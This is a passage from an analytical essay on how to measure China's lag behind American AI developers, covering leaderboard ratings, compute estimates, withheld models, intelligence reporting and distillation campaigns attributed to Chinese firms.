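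Arena uses *Elo* ratings, which come from chess. A model's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model should therefore win about 56% of votes. The percentage gap between the ratings depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on the leaderboard would lower the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but neither change would affect the model's expected share of votes.

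Even the 56% is easy to misread, because Arena measures the odds of pleasing a user. If most requests are easy enough for both models, votes will split almost evenly regardless of how the models compare on harder ones. CAISI's scale also uses 400 points for tenfold odds, but it measures the odds of solving a hard task, and on it GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points in May 2026.

The 3% gap reported in October 2026 comes instead from a single benchmark, LiveBench. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence based the figure on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 and the Anthropic model's 83.4. Its figure had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. LiveBench's scale has a real zero, so the percentage is meaningful, but it necessarily shrinks as both models approach 100. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's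 fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's failed 14% more often. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

### What distorts the scores

When leading models score near the maximum on a benchmark, followers look close behind until harder tests replace it. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the research firm SemiAnalysis describes as the first time the gap closed. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, its first model built for step-by-step reasoning, and a new gap appeared on the new tests that came with reasoning models. On Epoch AI's scale, V3 was nearly four points ahead of GPT-4o but almost ten behind the full version of o1, which had come out nine days before V3.

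Developers also tune their models for well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more for public ones. It says its four-month estimate of their lag is therefore probably too low. V4 Pro's poor result on CAISI's private PortBench fits this pattern.

Whether a model seems to have caught up with its rivals can depend on which skills are tested. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. But on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, 24 tested vision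 or work as an agent. By scaling01's count, none of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

Anyone who combines many tests into an index still has to decide how much each one counts. The company Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand, and by scaling01's count, agent work and short programming problems made up 58% of the total in July 2026. On that index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the neighbouring American models and 2.9 months behind on fitted lines, less than half its lags on the ECI. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. If that is right, both results are reasonable because the two indices measure different things.

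The two kinds of measurement can also show different trends. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in May 2026 that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. The index's choice of skills is a likelier cause than its ceiling of 100, which compresses the leaders' gains. Those skills are highly visible and easy to train for, and when scaling01 mathematically removed the ceiling's effect, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement on the index than the American companies. Distillation may also have contributed, as may the decision to look only at the two fastest Chinese developers.

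Revisions to an index make comparisons over time harder still. In August 2026, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported scores of 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 53 for GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* gives them 51 and 39 on version 4.3 of the index. The gap grew from 10 points to 12, or from 16% of the leader's score to 24%, although neither model had changed. The same August article put Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 three points behind Opus 5. The 18-point gap in November comes partly from the new method and partly from new American models, though it could be mistaken for a collapse on the Chinese side.

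Staggered releases also cause sudden changes in the measured lag. On 19 April 2026 the best Chinese model on the ECI was GLM-5.1, with 149.9 points, just below GPT-5. With no allowance for ties, China was 8.4 months behind that day. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day, 1.7 points higher, and the lag dropped to 5.0 months. A gain of only 1.7 points had this effect because it put Kimi K2.6 above GPT-5, whose score had remained the highest of any American model for more than three months. A lag averaged over many days is less sensitive to such jumps than one measured on the day of a launch, when public interest is greatest.

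Conflicting scores may also add to the fear of losing that Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, because people can find a leaderboard to support almost any view of the race.

### Where developers catch up

Leaderboards may also influence what developers work on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a game in which each developer divides its investment among skills to improve its chances of beating rivals. In this model, the gaps between developers close over time if investment in a skill brings diminishing returns and a developer that trails in it can still improve quickly. Developers can still keep different strengths if each finds different skills easy to improve.

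They then looked for these patterns in Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, they compared each new model's gain in a category with how far the developer had previously trailed its best rival there. They adjusted for each developer's usual gains in a category and for the category's overall progress in each quarter. A gap 10 points wider was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

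Raman and colleagues found that developers improved most where they themselves were weak, and not simply where a rival was unusually strong. Chance could produce a similar pattern, because a model with an unluckily low rating will seem to trail badly and its successor will seem to leap forward, but they checked for this and found that noise alone did not explain the result. This suggests that a rival's next model is most likely to change in the categories where its current model is worst. Some differences last, however. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter, including Anthropic's weakness in the English category.

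The top of the leaderboard also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. The study ranks models regardless of country, so it is weak evidence about China, and it cannot establish that leaderboards caused the crowding. The ECI does not show the same convergence at the very top, where the average gap for open-weight models did not shrink between Epoch AI's two measurements. Votes may be getting closer because more models now answer ordinary requests well enough that users have little reason to prefer one.

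## Counting chips, power, talent and money

To estimate what a rival could build next year, analysts count the resources it would need, mainly chips. A developer must acquire chips before training starts, so analysts can count them before there is a finished model to test or rank. Evidence of the chips also appears in company accounts, customs records and satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Anyone tracking that growth had reason to expect larger models before OpenAI released them.

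Chinese systems are harder to count because China discloses little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the total for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

### Estimating a country's compute

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts first convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The best chip China's Huawei is making in 2026 counts as about half an H100, while Nvidia's average chip this year counts as nearly four. A plain count of chips therefore understates the US lead in computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, a threefold difference, and noted that the gap in computing power was larger.

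The next step is to count the chips China makes itself. Huawei's output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that keep a processor supplied with data, so Epoch AI adds up the memory Huawei can obtain. Its median estimate for 2026 is 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. Together, these 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provides less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

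Estimates of chip production depend heavily on which bottleneck they consider. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it made nothing else, but Epoch AI's figures imply that there would be no memory for most of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI is. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, Feith quotes IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

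Even legal chip imports are hard to count, because a chip approved for sale may not be delivered. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026, but Beijing has in effect blocked them to help domestic chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes as mostly useful for simpler work.

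Analysts estimate chip smuggling from indictments, news reports and mismatches in trade data. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in total through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute.

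Chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries are even harder to count, since cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to whom. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, ChinaTalk had a new model, and its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth.

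Totals in H100-equivalents still need adjusting. The unit measures theoretical speed, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of theirs than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature. Only part of a country's compute goes to training. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve customers. Training a frontier model also takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so scattered chips are of little use. When ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share rises from a fifth to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

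These are the main totals from 2026:

| Estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | Chips from all sources, including rented ones | 2.7 million H100-equivalents | – |
| ChinaTalk, April | Chips needed for the work that China's AI industry does | 2.8 million | – |
| IFP, October | Chips from all sources, including rented ones | 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027 | About 16 times China's training compute |
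| Epoch AI, October | Where chips have ended up since 2022 | About 10% of the world total | 72% |

The two ChinaTalk writers did not share their numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, though the second writer concedes that much of the demand-side figure is guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. The IFP figures, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, are higher partly because they came six months later.

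Epoch AI's percentages imply that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while IFP puts the ratio at 16. Epoch AI counts all chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company does not count toward China's total. IFP considers only compute for training. Because IFP's ratio is more than twice Epoch AI's, quoting either without saying what it covers can mislead readers about the size of the American advantage.

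### From a compute ratio to a lag

A ratio of chips can be turned into a lag if one knows how fast the leader's compute has grown. Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor of g each year. It was then smaller by a factor of g^t at a time t years ago. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute today has what the leader had when g^t was equal to R, which gives

t = ln R / ln g.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold deficit in training compute equals a lag of ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years. Yet Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of only seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

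Much of the discrepancy comes from what the formula leaves out. It finds the date when the leader had the follower's present amount of *compute*, but the leader was then using older methods. A follower training a model today can use whatever has since become known. If better methods make each chip a times as productive every year, and the follower has all of them, the formula becomes

t = ln R / ln (g × a).

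In January 2025, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. Some of that comes from better hardware, so a = 4 is probably a little high, but it shows the size of the effect:

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag if the follower has only old methods | Lag if it has all the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 17 months | 8 months |
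| 10 times | 20 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 24 months | 12 months |

IFP's own result is close to the last column. According to IFP's analysis, summarised in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a 16-fold advantage in training compute would mean a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Distillation cuts that lead by about half, to the six and a half months that IFP measures.

Distillation may well explain the remaining difference, but so could the choice to compare national totals. CSIS argues that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer, and that it has enough to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips. The leading American companies split their country's compute among themselves and with many other users, so the best Chinese developer's compute deficit may be much smaller than 16-fold.

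The formula is also sensitive to errors in the count. Doubling R adds six months to the lag in the middle column and three in the last. Estimates of China's compute can easily be off by a factor of two, and a six-month error is nearly as large as the lag that tests measure. The lag also depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute slowed to that pace, a tenfold deficit with old methods would mean a lag of two and a half years.

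### DeepSeek's R1

At the end of 2024 the most advanced AI companies were all American, and the United States had been restricting sales of its best chips to China for two years. DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1, which was V3 with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview the previous September, although a forecast based on chips alone would have put Chinese models well behind. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, and many people concluded that China had caught up.

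DeepSeek's reported cost of $6 million added to the shock, but it covered only the training of V3. It excluded the experiments that led to V3, the purchase of chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1, though Amodei thought this last stage was probably very cheap. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Comparing the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending therefore meant comparing the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars on the same narrow basis.

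According to Amodei, DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the trend. If costs fall fourfold in a year and V3 had about half the effective compute of the American models, it should have cost an eighth as much. Amodei had argued for export controls a few weeks earlier, but the calculation does not depend on his position.

The chip count also gives a reasonable estimate here if one counts the right chips. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many as the major American companies. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 6 to 9.5 months with old methods, or 3 to 5 months with all the new ones. Either would have been a better forecast than "well behind", which people had inferred from the existence of export controls without checking how many chips DeepSeek owned. Some of those chips were still legal to sell, and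 others had probably arrived before the US government banned them.

R1 also came at a time when more compute mattered less than usual. Training models to reason was new, and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought large gains. A developer with a good base model could afford that. Amodei expected more chips to become an advantage again once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this training.

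Both sides of the export-control debate saw R1 as support for their position. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity pushed its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity was not the main reason for its innovations. He argued that the controls would matter more once training needed millions of chips, which are harder to smuggle than tens of thousands.

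Events over the following months partly supported the view that chips still mattered, though mainly for running models. In the summer of 2025 Moonshot apologised to users for Kimi K2's slowness, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Chinese models still lagged American ones in capability, contrary to what the panic over R1 implied, but the gap did not grow much while American companies bought far more chips.

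### Anthropic's claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but not enough chips. It says the lag stayed short because they smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, and because they distil American models. If Washington and its allies stopped both the chip access and the distillation, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

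The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American developers reach in 2028. In the other, the United States has done little or has loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces, so being slightly behind puts it at little disadvantage.

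Anthropic does not derive its range of 12 to 24 months, but the formula gives a way to check it. The paper cites a study in which tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. That implies a lead of 21 months if Chinese developers have only old methods and 10 months if they have all the new ones. Stopping distillation would not stop them from reading papers or hiring people, so the lower half of Anthropic's range looks more plausible than the upper half. Anthropic argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments, discover better methods sooner and so extend its lead. More experiments would extend the lead only to the extent that the developer can keep those methods to itself.

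Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He lists seven assumptions that he says the paper makes without good grounds. One is that the contest will be decided within two years. Ding thinks this deadline keeps moving, because Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026–27, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028.

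Another assumption is that armed forces can put new AI capabilities to use "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to change armies. Ding acknowledges that AI might spread faster if it helps to improve itself. But when three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up after the AI, and a whole economy or army would have much more to reorganise. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American ones.

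Most of this concerns whether a lead would matter, and Ding does not dispute the chip counts. On distillation, Ding questions the effect of Anthropic's broad language on American developers, and whether the company has standing to complain after it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. Neither point concerns how much distillation helps Chinese developers. But Ding's doubts about timing do affect the case for export controls. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and controls that encourage it to do so become less attractive.

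One of Anthropic's proposals has been tested since 19 November 2026, when American rules began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks will have delayed China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The article's headline figure is a six-month delay. Adding six months to today's lag would reach the bottom of Anthropic's range only if capability were delayed as much as compute, and ChinaTalk expects the effect on capability to be smaller.

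Moonshot has usually had about six months between major releases. The company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release and may not appear until 2027. American companies are also cracking down on distillation, so observers will not be able to tell from a delay alone whether the curbs on overseas compute or the crackdown caused it. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, and its success would be evidence against the forecasts of delay.

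### Electricity, talent, data and money

According to the same article, China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. If talent or energy were the limit on AI progress, China should already be level or ahead.

Chinese chips need more power for the same compute, which reduces the advantage China gets from its larger electricity supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. On these figures, a Chinese operator needs almost twice the power for the same compute. Horinger uses older Huawei chips, so newer sites may be more efficient.

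Electricity is a poor guide to next year's models, but it could be more useful for estimating progress over the next decade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, nearly five times what OpenAI had in total in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the United States will find enough electricity through 2028, but agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

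Talent is harder to dismiss, because DeepSeek's researchers got so much out of their chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. But skilled researchers need chips for their experiments, and one Shanghai investor fears that some will leave if the chips run out. The number of researchers also changes slowly, so it can help explain why a country stays close to the frontier but is little help in predicting when the country's next model will arrive.

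Data is the least useful of these signals. Chinese developers can use the West's public data as well as their own, so neither side has an obvious shortage that would predict a lag. Patents are no better a guide, since China receives around 74% of AI patents and its models still trail.

The gap in spending is closer to the gap in chips. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for China's four major players. That ratio is 7.5, and Epoch AI's ratio for chips is seven. Money also buys less in China, where a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly cost $2.8 million this autumn, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere.

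Revenue helps predict which developers can keep buying chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other businesses to pay for chips and are believed to have large stockpiles. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and depend on new releases to raise funds, so a chip shortage that delays one model could also make it harder to fund the next.

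## Intelligence reports, copied models and systems not yet released

Tests and chip counts don't cover a model that a rival has trained but not released. A developer may hold a model back to finish safety tests, to free up enough chips to serve customers, or because it considers the model too dangerous to sell. The time between having a model internally and releasing it is called the *deployment lag*, and it distorts comparisons between developers whose lags differ.

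### Models held back

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a useful case because its deployment lag is known. Employees had a version six weeks before the launch. After announcing the model in April 2026, Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* names Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them, and the security association ASIS International put the total at 40 later that month.

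When a follower releases a model as good as one the leader released earlier, outsiders see the time between the two releases. The time between the dates on which each developer first had its model is different:

internal lag = public lag + leader's deployment lag − follower's deployment lag

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 4.2 months after Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's tests it was nearly as good at writing working attacks. Treating the two as equal at that task, the internal lag depends on when Z.ai's own staff first had GLM-5.3:

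| Z.ai first has GLM-5.3 (assumed) | Z.ai's deployment lag | Public lag | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | None | 4.2 months | 5.6 months |
| 31 July | 2 weeks | 4.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 July | 6 weeks | 4.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 22 May | 12 weeks | 4.2 months | 2.9 months |

If both companies waited six weeks to release their models, the delays cancel and the public estimate is right. Moving the one unknown date by 12 weeks roughly halves the estimate. Z.ai has a reason to release quickly because it depends on new releases to raise money. The upper rows are therefore probably more accurate than the last row.

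Rankings can also change faster than developers' capabilities do when developers delay releasing their models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from four American companies. If those companies wait as long to release models as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they may already have been running some of the newer models internally when Kimi K3 ranked third.

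Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. Unreleased Chinese models could only make it smaller. It would be larger if American developers were holding back more than Chinese developers, which the US government can learn about through a voluntary scheme from June 2026. Under the scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluates new American models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers can also ask how the agency would classify a model they are still working on. American officials have no similar way to learn about unreleased models at Chinese companies.

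Foreign evaluators may soon see even less of China's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to them. In one of the article's three scenarios, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries, and foreigners hear only rumours of it. CAISI and Epoch AI would then be testing older models, and their published estimates of China's lag could grow even while Chinese developers were catching up.

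### What intelligence agencies have said in public

Learning about hidden models is a job for intelligence agencies, which publish very little on the subject. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, issues an unclassified threat assessment every year. In the March 2026 edition, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and write that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The AI chapter does not estimate how far behind Chinese models are or forecast when they will reach a given level.

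A year earlier, ODNI (2025) had written that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, but it gave no odds on the strategy's success. It judged that Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. About the kind of model that now dominates the debate, it said only that Chinese developers were producing a large number.

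The agencies do publish long-range numbers on other subjects. In the 2026 assessment, they project that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Missiles are easier to forecast because they need factories and test flights that satellites can observe. ODNI offers policymakers further information in classified settings, so the agencies may have an unpublished AI forecast with specific dates.

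It is hard to find a public order that requires American agencies to estimate how fast rivals' AI is improving. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced a Biden-era document. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum covers how American agencies should adopt AI, for instance by buying from several suppliers and building secure computing centres, and mentions no duty to track foreign models. The clearest public instruction is still the one telling CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, but CAISI can test only the models it can obtain.

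The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Husted and Warner, would create a broader duty to report to Congress, first within 180 days of becoming law and then every year for three years. Officials would have to compare the most important Chinese models with the best American ones in hacking, biology and the automation of AI research. They would also have to describe the computing power of China's five most capable organisations and the methods, including distillation, by which Chinese developers take American technology. The report would have to state whether each model is publicly available, which suggests that the senators want unreleased models covered too. The bill would require a projection of the next year's chip production, but it would require only measurements and comparisons of models, not forecasts.

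On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Force" that Clayton leads, with members from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force is meant to keep America ahead. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. These tasks do not include estimating China's progress, although Clayton is better placed than any previous AI adviser to ask for an estimate.

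### Distillation as evidence

American companies can get evidence about rivals without spies. To distil a closed model, a rival has to send it a very large number of requests, which the company running the model can examine.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the committee. Google and Anthropic published reports on distillation that year, and Toner (2026) cited them before a Senate committee. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar accusation, arguing that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

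The most detailed public account came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It accuses six Chinese companies. The details below come from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*:

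| Company | Period | American models | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, writing, agent work, legal tasks |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics, vision |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Improvements to its Qwen models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | – | Reasoning, coding |
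| MiniMax | – | Claude, among others | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over pools of accounts and sent them through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. In some prompts, they asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because American developers hide much of that reasoning. Signs of a campaign include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that hit their usage limits almost at once, and many accounts that change their behaviour together.

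Records like these are good evidence that someone sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how much the answers helped. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, but establishing that would require knowing how the developers used the answers and how good their models would have been without them. The list for DeepSeek includes Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, six months after the R1 model that shocked investors, so at least part of the list must concern later work. The agencies are also careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

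Before a rival releases a model, the requests indicate which skills it is trying to improve. By mid-2026 Z.ai had gathered billions of tokens from two recent American models, and it released GLM-5.3 in August. An American company that had noticed the requests could have expected better reasoning from Z.ai's next model before any leaderboard listed it.

But the signal is easy to misread over time because companies count only the campaigns they catch. The count can rise because detection has improved, or fall because copiers have become better at disguising themselves, even if the amount of copying hasn't changed. The agencies have also advised American companies to secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers with no way of knowing. The practice would also complicate forecasts, because the same volume of requests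 would help a rival less than before.

Chinese officials reject the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*, and in September its spokesman Liu Chang described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Neither statement addresses the account patterns that the agencies describe. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is common and often legitimate within the industry, so the dispute is partly about whether it was done with permission.

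### Whether a distilled model shows a rival's own ability

Forecasters need to know how a rival's model got its skills, because a developer that relies on copying another model will slow down if it loses access to the original. This makes no difference to someone defending against a hacker who uses the model.

The Decoder looks for signs of copying in Kimi K3's uneven results, which were strong on general tests and weak on hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect many examples of programming but very few of hacking. Kimi K3's results are consistent with copying, but they would look the same if Moonshot had not worked on hacking, which is missing from the benchmarks it chose to publish.

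GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, yet its model nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks, the kind of output safeguards are supposed to block. Z.ai could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so either it developed much of this skill itself, or general reasoning and programming skills copied from other models carried over to hacking. The second possibility is realistic, since Anthropic says some of Mythos Preview's own hacking skills emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. But if such skills carry over so easily, blocked hacking answers are a less convincing reason for Kimi K3's weakness.

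Test scores cannot establish how much of a model's ability its developer could have produced alone. A better test would be how Chinese models progress after American companies cut off access. If IFP is right that distillation has halved the American lead, Chinese models released after an effective crackdown should fall further behind. If they keep pace even without new chips, their developers depended less on distillation than the agencies believe.

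### How people in China judged the American lead

Chinese commentators had to judge Mythos Preview without being able to test it, just as American officials must judge hidden Chinese models. Most took Anthropic's claims seriously. In the reactions that ChinaTalk translated, analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China warned that a "generational gap" in advanced security work might widen and would be difficult to close soon. They were concerned about access to the model as much as the model itself. Glasswing's members could use it to find and repair flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also use, while Chinese security firms had to search for the same flaws without it.

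Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, was more pessimistic. It called the belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up an illusion created by the past few years, when American developers sold their best models to almost anyone. Once they stop, followers can no longer distil the best model or even study how it solves problems. On this view, a longer deployment lag both hides the leader's position and slows the follower. The argument is weaker if the leader soon sells something nearly as good, and the advisory's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 suggests that this happened.

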